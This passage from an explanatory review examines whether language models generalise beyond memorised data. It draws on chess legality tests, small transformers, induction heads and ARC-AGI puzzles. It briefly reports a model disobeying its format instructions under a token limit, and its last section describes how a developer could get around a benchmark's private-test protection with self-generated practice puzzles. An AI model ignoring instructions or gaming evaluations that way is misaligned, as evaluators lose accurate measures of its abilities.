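The share of illegal moves rose steeply as the positions became less familiar. The GPT rows in the table use the second notation, which gives the start and target squares of each move. The other two rows use standard chess notation.

| Model and setting | Familiar (% illegal) | Intermediate (% illegal) | Random (% illegal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 |
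| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended reasoning off | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |

Pleiss and colleagues consider this stronger evidence than the decline in move quality. Even strong players might choose worse moves on a strange board, because they rely heavily on recognising familiar arrangements of pieces. But a bishop moves the same way in every position, and checking whether a move is legal takes no strategic judgement. A strange board should slow down someone who knows the rules, but it should not make them play illegal moves more often.

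The argument is sound in principle, but the random boards also made it harder to choose a legal move. The player to move was in check in 54% of the random positions, compared with 3.4% of the intermediate ones and 0.4% of the familiar ones. A player in check must move the king to safety, block the attack or capture the attacking piece, so most moves that would otherwise be legal are not. A model that knew how every piece moves but overlooked checks would therefore make illegal moves far more often on the random boards than in the openings.

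In one of the random positions, White is in check and has a pawn one step from becoming a queen. GPT-3.5 promoted the pawn, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning captured with a knight. Both moves were illegal because they left White in check. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 responded to the check by capturing the attacking piece. This was legal but lost 992 centipawns compared with the right move, which was to step aside with the king.

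According to the paper's appendix, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves in 21.9% of the random positions where it was in check and in 0.9% of the others (about 2 out of 230). Its illegal moves therefore came almost entirely from failing to deal with check. The models without reasoning also struggled when they were not in check. In positions without check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves still rose from 32.7% in the intermediate set to 51.7% in the random one.

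The increase in illegal moves from the familiar to the intermediate set is better evidence that performance depends on familiarity, because positions in both sets have nearly all their pieces and few involve check. Claude Opus 4.6's rate of illegal moves rose from 2.2% to 17.0%, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 0.2% to 8.2%. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made no illegal moves in either set.

#### Reading the board and answering in the right format

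The models were given each position as text rather than as a picture. The notation describes the board row by row, with letters for pieces and digits for runs of empty squares, so a row with only a white pawn in the fifth column is written 4P3. Finding out whether a bishop is attacking a king requires counting columns in several rows and comparing them. The text for a random board may also split into less familiar tokens than the text for a common opening.

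Some illegal moves may therefore come from misreading the board. Pleiss and colleagues tested two notations for the answer but only one for the position. They argue that a system with general ability should be able to fall back on reading character by character. That is a fair demand, but misreading the board is a different problem from being unable to apply the rules. A model that misreads the board can make an illegal move even if it applies the rules correctly. A person playing from the same line of text, without a board to look at, would probably make illegal moves too.

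A limit of 1,024 tokens per answer also affected Claude's scores. The prompt asked for a move and a justification of at most three sentences in a fixed format. In 200 of the 500 random positions, Claude disobeyed these instructions and reached the limit while reasoning in ordinary prose. It was trying to write the chain of thought that the setting had turned off. The researchers counted a cut-off answer as an illegal move if it contained no legal one, and such answers make up about 197 of Claude's 360 failures on random boards. Without the cut-off answers, its illegal-move rate there falls from 72.0% to 54.3%. The lower figure isn't a proper estimate either, because the remaining 300 positions may be easier than average. But Claude still failed to give a legal move in more than half of the answers it finished, so the limit doesn't explain the whole decline.

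The study has no human players. Pleiss and colleagues instead cite an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan as evidence that people keep to the rules in unfamiliar conditions. Novices and experts had to detect checks, and both groups made errors less than 1% of the time, even when letters replaced the usual symbols for the pieces. But this was a simplified task with an unfamiliar notation, so we can't infer from it how often people would overlook a check on a crowded random board, especially when they have to answer quickly.

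### Does reasoning only amplify memory?

In absolute terms, reasoning helped GPT-5 most on random positions, where its average loss fell from about 846 to 299 centipawns. On familiar positions, the loss fell from about 51 to 12. In relative terms, random positions improved least, with a 65% reduction in loss, compared with 77% on familiar positions and 85% on intermediate ones.

Pleiss and colleagues emphasise the relative gains because the baselines were so different. They also divide these gains by the number of tokens GPT-5 used, which gives an improvement per 1,000 tokens of 22.5% on familiar positions, 7.2% on intermediate ones and 3.8% on random ones. From this they conclude that chain of thought mainly amplifies memorisation.

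That conclusion doesn't follow from the calculation. GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens on a familiar position and 17,000 on a random one. A model can reduce its loss by at most 100%, so even perfect play on every random position would have given GPT-5 a gain of only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens, far below the 22.5% for the openings. The measure therefore lowers a model's score for thinking longer about harder positions, even though a sensible player would do the same.

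The plain relative gains don't fit the claim very well either. If reasoning mainly amplified memory, it should have helped most with the openings, but it helped most with the intermediate positions, none of which were in the database. Those positions may still resemble ordinary chess closely enough for stored knowledge to help. But that explanation makes the claim hard to test, because any success on an unfamiliar position can then count as memory.

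Whether the gap between familiar and random positions widens with reasoning also depends on how one scores illegal moves. When we exclude those moves and use the second notation, more reasoning reduces the loss by 65% on both sets, and the ratio between their losses stays at about 20. However, with minimal reasoning GPT-5 made legal moves in only 35% of the random positions, and those were probably the easier ones, which weakens this comparison.

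GPT-5's illegal moves on random boards fell from 65.0% to 12.4% with more reasoning. This is the best evidence that reasoning does more than help recall. GPT-5 can't have recalled which moves were legal on a board that wasn't in its training data, so it had to work out from the text where the pieces stood and then apply the rules.

Pleiss and colleagues describe diminishing returns across three models, but this slowdown depends on the same choice of settings. With GPT-5 using minimal reasoning, the average loss on random positions fell by 9.1% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and by only 5.7% from GPT-4o to GPT-5. With moderate reasoning, the drop from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is about two thirds.

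Even so, an average loss of 299 centipawns is poor play. Illegal moves account for about 120 of those centipawns, but GPT-5's legal moves on random boards were still far worse than its opening moves. Without matched positions or human players for comparison, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from unfamiliarity rather than difficulty. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge this limit on their move-quality results and propose a follow-up using rare positions with the same material and number of legal moves as common ones.

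### A small transformer trained only on chess

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) provide evidence that transformers, the networks behind language models, can learn rules that hold everywhere, despite the illegal moves described above. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on more than 500 million positions from online games, each paired with Stockfish's preferred move. The model reads the same row-by-row notation as the language models. It picks a move without searching ahead, and nothing in the system forces that move to be legal.

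The researchers controlled the training data, as in other experiments with small models, so they could remove whole types of position. They took out boards that can arise only after a pawn has been promoted, such as those with three white queens or with two white bishops on squares of the same colour. The trained model made legal moves in all the familiar test positions, 97.2% of those with too many pieces of one type, and 97.6% of those with bishops on same-coloured squares. On custom boards with two to four white rooks and up to fifteen white knights, it made legal moves 90.2% of the time.

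Those custom boards are stranger than most of the ones Pleiss and colleagues used, but choosing a legal move on them is easier in one respect. Black has only a king, so White, who is to move, can never be in check. In a set of 1,000 puzzles with unseen piece combinations, the small model made four illegal moves, all with a pinned piece, which must stay put because it shields its own king. Like GPT-5's failures, these occurred where a move's legality depends on the safety of the king as well as on how the piece moves.

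Its choice of moves was less robust than its grasp of the rules. It matched Stockfish's first choice in 70.5% of familiar puzzles and 67.7% of unseen ones, but in only 2.0% of the positions with extra knights and rooks. The last figure probably exaggerates the decline, because White may have dozens of winning moves with so much extra material, and Mészáros and colleagues note that agreement with Stockfish falls when there are more good moves.

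Whole games give clearer evidence. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the model came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces. In Horde, where one side has 36 pawns and no king, it came last against a related engine that can play the variant. The paper's 2026 conference version, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, has a more cautious title and describes the model's rule-based reasoning as robust but its strategic reasoning as more limited.

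The small chess network played against people and other programs on the chess site Lichess, where its rating was about the same in Chess960 (1571) as in ordinary chess (1550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that shuffled starting positions hurt human players too, because people also depend on memorised openings, whereas Stockfish searches in the same way from any position. If they are right, some loss of playing strength on unfamiliar boards is normal for any player who has learned from experience. That would not explain why the large language models make illegal moves. The chess network is much smaller than any of them, yet it learned the rules well enough to apply them to new boards, so a lack of practice with written board positions is a more likely cause than the type of network.

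### Results from newer reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) reports human scores on positions like those in the intermediate set. The research institute generated 100 puzzles, each with one best move, from games in which each side made six random moves and Stockfish then played on at varying strengths. Five experienced players, most rated between 1700 and 2400, each tried 20 puzzles and got between 40% and 75% right. The four who reported their times took from 2 to nearly 7 minutes per puzzle.

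When the test came out in December 2025, no leading model had reached 40%. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 64%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). The comparison with human players is rough, because their puzzles were somewhat harder than the full set and Epoch AI revised the test in October 2026. But a score in the range of experienced players is hard to explain by recall, since Epoch AI generated the positions itself and they appear in no other source.

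Whole games are less useful for this question because they start from the most familiar position, but they can still reveal weak play. In *LLM Chess* (2025), more than 50 models played against an opponent that moved at random, and many could not beat it consistently even though they could ask for a list of legal moves.

Changing a rule of chess avoids one weakness of the random boards, because researchers can use the same positions under both sets of rules. In atomic chess, a capture also blows up the neighbouring pieces. *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization* (Co and Konuganti) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 200 positions under both sets of rules. The models' moves lost 2.1 to 4.6 times as much winning probability under atomic rules as under the usual rules.

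The researchers picked positions where ordinary chess habits conflict with the new rule, so the result describes a bad case rather than average play. Atomic chess may also be harder to calculate than ordinary chess. In the most common failure, a model applied the new rule correctly to part of the position, but its conclusion didn't affect which move it chose. Such a model has understood the instruction, as GPT-4 had when it could count in base 9 but got most of the sums wrong.

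*RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on problems in which the solver sees a chess position and has to work out how it came about, either by constructing a legal game of an exact length or by proving what the last moves must have been. Astra, running at high reasoning effort, tried each of 12 problems twice without tools and twice with the ability to run code. It failed to give the required answer in 22 of 24 attempts without tools and in 18 of 24 with code.

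Pricope chose the problems largely because Astra had failed on them, so these rates overstate its weakness. Without code, Astra failed at least one of two attempts on 47 of the 58 problems in the wider pool. The problems are also compositions for specialists, and Pricope reports no human scores.

One problem required a game of 45 single moves. Astra found one of 47 and declared 45 impossible because a pawn on g6 blocked a bishop's path. In the solution, the bishop passes through g6 before the pawn gets there. In another problem, Astra ruled out a square for Black's king because the white queen attacked it. It applied the rule about check at the wrong moment, since a king may begin its turn in check as long as it then escapes.

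Pricope suspects that the training data contain few worked explanations of such problems, since archives often print only the solution, but he hasn't measured this. The length of the argument is another possible cause. A proof about the last few moves may depend on captures and promotions much earlier in the game, and one wrong deduction invalidates it.

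## Small models whose training data are fully known

Researchers who train a model from scratch, as with the chess network, know exactly what its training data contain, so they can rule out contamination and define "out-of-distribution" precisely. But such models are usually very small and trained on artificial data, so applying the results to a model trained on much of the web requires a separate argument.

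### Shifting letters

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models on two operations that change short strings of letters. F1 is rot-13, the 13-letter shift from the cipher tests, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Given ABCD and the labels F1 F2, a model should first write NOPQ, which serves as its chain of thought, and then the answer, OPQN.

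Two operations, F1 and F2, can be combined into four two-step instructions: F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 and F2 F2. Models tested on the same instructions they had trained on wrote both steps correctly every time. When they trained on three of the four and were tested on the fourth, they scored 0.01%. Even those correct answers were luck, because the two operations sometimes give the same result. Both turn ANAN into NANA, for example, so a model that applies the wrong one is still right. This is true of 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings, or 0.006%, which rounds to the models' score.

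The models made systematic errors. One had trained only on applying F1 (rot-13) and then F2 (moving the first letter to the end). When asked to apply F1 twice to HUSP, it correctly wrote UHFC for the first step, but then wrote F2 instead of F1 and moved the first letter to the end. The right answer was HUSP, because a second rot-13 undoes the first.

Models trained on F1 F2 and tested on F2 F1 got every answer right but every intermediate string wrong, because they kept to the order they knew and these two operations give the same result in either order. To test a case where order matters, Zhao and colleagues added a third operation, which reverses the string. Moving the first letter of ABCD to the end and then reversing gives ADCB, while reversing first gives CBAD. Models that had seen only one order scored zero on the other, for both answers and intermediate strings.

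Changes in length were just as damaging. Models trained on four-letter strings scored 100% on those and zero on strings of two, three, five or six letters. Given the five letters IGLLQ, one model answered with four, TYYV, instead of TYYDV. In the format tests, the researchers added noise by inserting, deleting or replacing parts of the prompt. Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, fine-tuned (trained further) on the task, fell from 100% to 10.0% at a noise level of 5% and to 0.2% at 30%. But some of these edits change the question itself. For instance, deleting one of the two labels leaves a one-step problem.

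### What the models could have worked out

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain of thought is a "brittle mirage" that looks like logical inference but only matches patterns from the training data. However, no learner could have passed some of their tests. In the one they call out-of-distribution, a model trains only on the instruction F2 F2 and then has to carry out F1 F1, but F1 is an arbitrary label and nothing in the model's training shows what it does.

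A test on new letters has a similar problem. A shift of 13 is one rule to someone who knows the alphabet, but a model that has never seen the alphabet in order has to learn it as 26 separate facts, because it can't infer what N becomes from the fact that A becomes N.

The test on new combinations is fairer, because the model has practised both operations. But if the training instructions are F1 F2, F2 F1 and F2 F2, then whenever F1 comes first, F2 comes second. The rule "after F1, do F2" therefore fits these examples as well as "do what the second label says". A person would probably choose the second rule, because they have followed instructions all their life. The model's failure shows that it didn't prefer this more general rule when it had only three combinations to learn from, but it is little evidence that the model would miss the rule after seeing hundreds.

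The models quickly learned to handle new combinations when these made up about 3 in every 20,000 fine-tuning examples. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch that slightly widens the training distribution. It could also mean that the models had already learned the separate operations and needed only a few examples to learn that the second label matters. Deciding between these readings would require testing whether the repair carries over to other missing combinations, but with two operations there are almost none left to test. On new strings of letters, the repair worked well only when the strings resembled those in training.

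The same pattern appeared in models ranging from 62,000 to 3 billion weights. Two larger models fine-tuned on the task, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, got 8.5% and 0.01% of the new combinations right.

A better objection is that nobody trained these models to reason. Their chain of thought was a single string in a fixed template, with no room to check the result or try something else. The two larger models were fine-tuned for 24,000 steps of 128 examples, about three million in total, all in one format, which would tend to teach a model to stick to that format. The models also had to learn what F1 and F2 do from training examples, whereas someone giving a prompted model a new task would normally explain it.

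The paper also offers a mathematical argument. Let B be the largest possible loss on one item, n the number of training items, and Δ the difference between the training and test distributions, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n).

The formula gives only an upper limit. If no test item could occur in training, as with a new combination, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss. The formula is therefore consistent with any result from complete failure to a perfect score, so the case against chain of thought depends on the experiments.

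### A puzzle solver that fails on easy boards

The models that learned two-step instructions also failed at one-step instructions. After fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B both scored zero on them. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) gives another example using the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia trained a small transformer on a million solutions, each consisting of a scrambled board followed by the moves a solving program made.

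The model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new boards. There are more than ten trillion possible boards, so it can't have memorised the solutions. Yet it failed on a board that was one move from solved, and on an already solved board, where it only had to write the symbol that ends the game. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million boards probably contains none. The training data included the final move of a puzzle a million times, but always at the end of a long solution and most likely never straight after the starting board. A person who can solve a scrambled board will find a nearly solved one trivial, because difficulty for people depends mainly on the number of moves, whereas for this model it depended on how closely the prompt resembled the training examples.

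### Lines and waves

Bhatia's model repeats a skill it learned in training. In-context learning is more demanding because the model has to find a rule from the examples in its prompt. *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, Google DeepMind, 2023) studied this with a transformer of 9.5 million weights. Each prompt contained numbers instead of words, giving the model several pairs of x and f(x), and the model had to predict f at a new x.

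In one experiment, every function in training was either a straight line or a wave. Given points from one of these functions, the model identified which kind it was and predicted well. The researchers also trained a model on two kinds of linear function in 20 variables, one that depended on all the variables and one that depended on only two. Even though it had to identify the kind, this model did about as well on each as a model trained only on that kind.

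The model trained on lines and waves made erratic predictions for sums of a line and a wave when both mattered. Its predictions were still reasonable when one of them made up most of the sum. The model also failed on waves so fast or so slow that they almost never appeared in training, though it handled fairly rare frequencies. The average frequency in training was 1, and only about 100 of a billion training examples had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5.

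The model was trained on lines and waves, but never on a sum of the two. Given points from such a sum, a statistician who was sure that every function was a line or a wave would fit one of them and also be wrong. But the model's predictions matched neither, and were worse than if it had chosen the nearest familiar function. Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may depend more on what the training data cover than on any general ability. They leave open whether this applies to language. When they tried to train a version that reads tokens, as language models do, it barely learned the task.

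### Keeping one rule when another is broken

In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) got more encouraging results from artificial languages with exact rules. In one language, every string obeys two rules: all the a's come before the b's, and there are as many a's as b's. So aabb belongs and abab doesn't. After training a model on such strings, the researchers had it continue bbaab. This start breaks the order rule, so it could never occur in training, but adding one a would make the numbers equal. They call it rule extrapolation when a model follows the rule that can still be satisfied.

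The table shows how often an LSTM and a transformer did this in six languages. An LSTM is an older network design that reads one symbol at a time. The last column shows how often the transformer kept the same rule when the prompt was ordinary. All figures are percentages.

| Language | Rule that can still hold | Chance | LSTM | Transformer | Transformer, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
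| First b, then any mix with an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50.0 | 86.2 | 44.5 | 39.3 |
| b's, then an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50.0 | 100.0 | 6.7 | 15.8 |
| a's, then as many b's | Equal numbers | 15.4 | 37.6 | 65.7 | 100.0 |
| a's, then as many b's, then as many c's | Equal numbers | 0.3 | 6.8 | 18.7 | 100.0 |
| Round and square brackets, properly nested | Square brackets match | 12.7 | 54.3 | 98.0 | 97.4 |
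| Round and square brackets, paired but free to cross | Square brackets match | 12.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |

The transformer didn't follow the rule even on ordinary prompts in the first two rows, so its poor scores there aren't failures to extrapolate. Transformers are known to have difficulty telling odd counts from even ones. In the other four languages, the transformer did far better than chance, and it was almost perfect on brackets. These figures somewhat overstate typical performance, because the researchers report the best accuracy each network reached during training.

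The training data don't determine how a forbidden start such as bbaab should continue, so a model that had learned only the set of permitted strings could write anything after it. The transformer mostly evened out the numbers of a's and b's, which suggests that it had learned the two rules at least partly separately. Mészáros and colleagues connect this with a preference for simple explanations. In their theory, an ideal learner gives each explanation that fits the data a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of the shortest program for it. The transformer did learn the simpler rule first, putting the a's before the b's long before it matched their numbers. The link between this preference and the scores in the table is still a conjecture.

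### How two layers copy a pattern

A transformer consists of layers, each with one or more attention heads. At each position in the text, a head looks back at earlier positions and copies information from some of them. Heads in two different layers can together carry out a rule that neither could carry out alone. Suppose the text contains K Q R somewhere and now ends in K Q. A model that copies patterns should write R next, and it can do so in three steps:

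1. In the first layer, a previous-token head adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The position of R now carries a record of Q.
2. In the second layer, an induction head compares the latest token, Q, with the records at all earlier positions. It finds a match at R.
3. The induction head copies the token at that position, and the model writes R.

None of these steps depends on what Q and R are. The n-gram programs in the tests with random languages copy in much the same way, but a transformer has to learn to do so.

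Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, observed this in a two-layer model with one attention head per layer. Its training sequences were 64 symbols long and mostly random, but each contained a stretch of 10 to 19 symbols that occurred twice. They tested the model on repeated stretches of 25 symbols, with all symbols equally common, whereas in training a few had been much more common than the rest.

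At first, the model learned only which symbols were common, and this didn't help on the test. At about step 2,000, its errors on both kinds of sequence dropped sharply. A one-layer model never got past the first stage, because an induction head has to search information written by an earlier layer.

The researchers could also see why the rule works for any symbol. The strength of a match is xᵀWy, where x is the vector (list of numbers) that represents the latest token, y is the vector in a record, and W combines the weights that write the record with those that read it. During the sudden improvement, W came close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which leaves a vector's direction unchanged. This made the strength roughly proportional to xᵀy, which is generally largest when the two tokens are the same, so the head can test for sameness without a separate entry for every symbol.

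All 64 symbols had appeared in training, so only their order and frequency were new. The same mechanism should work for a symbol in a new role, for example when a prompt uses "#@" as the name of a category. This is a clear case of a trained network applying a rule to patterns it has never seen, and we can follow each step, although the rule is only copying and most tasks need more.

### When training produces a general rule

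Song and colleagues also limited how many different repeated stretches the model saw. With 1,000, it learned a general rule for copying. With fewer than about 740, it didn't learn the rule within 20,000 steps, and when there were few enough, it memorised the stretches instead. Several other studies have found that more varied training moves a model from a narrow solution to a general one. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports this shift in problems as different as drawing balls from urns and fitting lines. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes a threshold of about 7,000 training tasks, above which a small transformer would settle on the general solution and never go on to memorise. These numbers depend on the set-up.

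A model may learn less from a thousand similar tasks than from a few different ones. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, measured how far apart the tasks were. Each task was a list of ten weights w, and the model had to predict y = w · x from earlier pairs of x and y. Treating each w as a direction from the centre of a ten-dimensional sphere, they trained models only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one, then tested them on all directions.

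When the training directions extended up to about 120° from the fixed direction, the models did well only on directions like those in training. When the range was wider, they did equally well on all directions, even those almost opposite the fixed one. In ten dimensions, a 120° range already includes about 94% of all directions, but the nearly opposite ones were still at least 55° from anything in the training data. On tasks outside the training range, the models did better than the best method that assumes every task lies within it, since such a method would never guess a task outside the range, however clear the examples.

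The narrow models did beat ordinary least squares, the standard general method for fitting such functions, within their own range and when the prompt contained few examples. Training rewards a model for using what its tasks have in common, so a narrow solution makes sense when the data are narrow. This may also explain why models that had seen three combinations of F1 and F2 didn't learn to use the second label.

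Results on combining skills are less consistent. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), Yuan and colleagues taught models single functions such as f and g while withholding f(g(x)), and reinforcement learning then helped the models acquire the combination. *Select and Improve* (2026) found the opposite with chains of small algebra problems. Although the models could solve the single problems, reinforcement learning improved performance on chains of three to five problems only if earlier training had included chains of two. *Select and Improve* notes the conflict with Yuan and colleagues but doesn't resolve it.

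Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the number game Countdown, where players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target (for instance, making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 5 + 7). After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and found solutions with new structures. They remained weak on expressions with most of the operations on the right-hand side, such as 9 − (8 ÷ (3 + 1)). In *OMEGA* (2025), by contrast, models often scored over 69% on separate mathematical skills after training on them, but this didn't reliably help with problems that needed two skills at once, and they scored near zero in most settings that called for a new strategy. So models can learn to combine skills in ways they haven't practised, but practising each skill separately is often not enough.

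### What carries over to large models

These scores don't apply to large language models. A model trained only on four-letter strings treats that length as part of the task. A large language model is trained on texts of many lengths, with instructions in many combinations, so it is generally more like the small models with varied training. It is harder to tell whether its training was varied enough in a particular area.

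Practising combinations seems to help larger models too. *Composition-RL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models of 4 to 30 billion weights, either on ordinary problems or on pairs in which the second problem needs the answer to the first. It then tested them on chains of three problems. Training on pairs raised the smallest model's score from 40.3% to 69.4% and the largest model's from 58.5% to 78.4%. These models had surely met problems with several steps before, so this is weaker evidence about new combinations than the experiments with fully known data. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the single skills, but that training on single skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

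Induction heads also matter in large models. When Song and colleagues disabled 250 of them in Llama 2 70B, its score on school mathematics problems with symbols in place of names fell from 87% to 10%. Disabling 250 random heads instead lowered the score to 76%.

Researchers can still control part of a larger model's training data. *Memory Dial* (Zhang and Emami, 2026) trained models of 82 million to 27 billion weights on data that included 50 questions from each of five tests but left out another 950 from each. It varied how strongly the training pushed a model towards certainty about its training text. Raising this from the lowest setting to the highest increased accuracy on the seen questions by about 10 percentage points in the smallest model and 21 in the largest, but barely changed accuracy on the unseen questions. Evidence that a model has memorised a lot therefore doesn't by itself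 show that it can't generalise.

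## ARC-AGI puzzles designed to be new

Outsiders can't control what a large commercial model trains on, so François Chollet tried to design a test on which memorisation would be useless. Every puzzle in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI (for artificial general intelligence), has its own rule, which the solver has to discover from very little evidence. Language models at first scored close to zero on each of the three versions released so far. But according to *Results*, a page from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5%, 95.8% and 100% on them in November 2026. The models may have become much better at handling new tasks, or the puzzles may no longer have been new to them.

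### Skill and the efficiency of learning it

Chollet explained the thinking behind the puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines skill as how well a system performs a task, and intelligence as how efficiently it turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at tasks it wasn't prepared for. A developer can make a chess program as strong as they like with enough hand-written rules or practice games, but the program may still be unable to learn draughts. Chollet calls this "buying" skill, and the resulting skill reflects the developer's resources more than the program's ability to learn.

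To make the idea precise, he uses shortest-program length, as *SuperARC* does. Leaving out some weights, his measure of intelligence is the average over many tasks of

GD / (P + E).

GD is the generalisation difficulty, the share of a good solution that doesn't follow from the shortest solution to the training cases. P (priors) is the share of the solution the system started with, and E (experience) is the amount of relevant information it received while learning, on the same scale. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a GD of 0.6, and both start with P = 0.2. If the first needs E = 0.4 and the second needs E = 2.8, they score 0.6/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1 and 0.6/(0.2 + 2.8) = 0.2. Extra training data can also lower GD, because fewer test cases are then unlike the training cases.

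Nobody can calculate this for a real system, because there is no general way to find the shortest program. The puzzles are a practical substitute, designed so that all solvers have about the same useful knowledge and very few examples, and differences in score reflect differences in learning.

That is why the puzzles assume only "core knowledge", a psychologists' term for concepts that people have from early childhood. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the third version, lists four kinds: objects that persist and collide, basic geometry such as symmetry and the difference between inside and outside, simple physics such as gravity and bouncing, and the idea that some things pursue goals. The games in that version contain no words, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go".

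### A grid puzzle in words

The first two versions of ARC-AGI use the same format. The solver sees two to six pairs of grids that show a hidden rule, then must apply the rule to a test grid (Case and Danger, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, 2026). A grid has up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours.

In the first pair of an invented puzzle, the input has a square outline of blue cells, five cells wide, on a black background. In the output, the nine black cells inside the outline are yellow. The rule could be to fill squares, to fill blue outlines or to colour the middle of the grid. The second input has a blue rectangle in one corner and a blue square with a cell missing from one side, and only the inside of the rectangle turns yellow. This rules out filling squares and colouring the middle, and it shows that the outline must have no gaps.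 A rule that fits both pairs is to turn every black cell yellow if blue cells completely enclose it. If the test grid has an irregular closed blue loop with a lone blue cell inside it, the solver should turn the black cells inside the loop yellow and leave the lone blue cell unchanged.

A model receives the grids as digits, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and 4 for yellow. The first square is `11111 10001 10001 10001 11111` and its solution is `11111 14441 14441 14441 11111`. A person can see at a glance that an outline is closed, but a model has to compare digits in the same column of different rows, much as it does when it reads a chess position. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%.

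### What raised scores on the first two versions

The winning program in the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles without a language model. It tried combinations of hand-written operations until one reproduced the examples. Over the next four years, developers increased the scale of language models more than 10,000-fold, but the best score of any system was still only about 34% in early 2024, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Chollet said that GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4o scored 5% (quoted in Willison, 2024).

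The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that models without a chain of thought can only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data, in line with Chollet's description of them as stores of programs. The low scores alone don't establish this. A model that has to write the output grid straight away can't test a rule against the examples and try another if it fails, and a person who had to answer the same way would also do badly.

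Scores rose sharply in the 2024 contest through test-time training, in which the solver trains its model further on each puzzle before answering. It makes extra practice examples from the puzzle's own pairs, such as by rotating them or swapping colours, and adjusts the model's weights to fit. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one such solver that then generates about 180 candidate answers per puzzle and ranks them with a score based on symmetry. The contest's winners reached 53.5%, and another team reached 55.5%. These systems changed their weights for every puzzle, so their scores are weak evidence of what a prompted model can do.

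Reasoning models raised the scores without this retraining. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. In Chollet's view, o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models had not. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, which was allowed, so the test puzzles had a familiar format but unfamiliar hidden rules.

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, usually combine two or more rules. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for a puzzle from the first version. At the launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported scores of 0% for models without reasoning and single digits for reasoning systems. The Decoder noted that the 2024 contest winners' system scored 3%, down from 53.5% on the first version. The 2025 winner reached 24% by training a model with 4 billion weights on synthetic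 puzzles and then on each test puzzle. Commercial reasoning models soon scored much higher, and by July 2026 ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) listed Anthropic's model at 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

Program search without any neural network has also improved. Case and Danger's solver, which looks for short programs that describe the examples well, solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Combined with the 2025 winner's system, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Reasoning models arguably do a kind of program search too, since they propose a rule in words, check it against the examples and revise it. *ARC Prize 2025* describes systems that repeatedly refine a candidate solution in this way.

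#### Practice on imitation puzzles

ARC Prize keeps its scoring puzzles private, but this only stops models from memorising those puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could get around this protection. A model writes new puzzles in the same style and tries to solve them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Because the checking is automatic, the process can cover millions of puzzles. A private puzzle might then closely resemble one the model had practised, even though its exact string of digits would be new.

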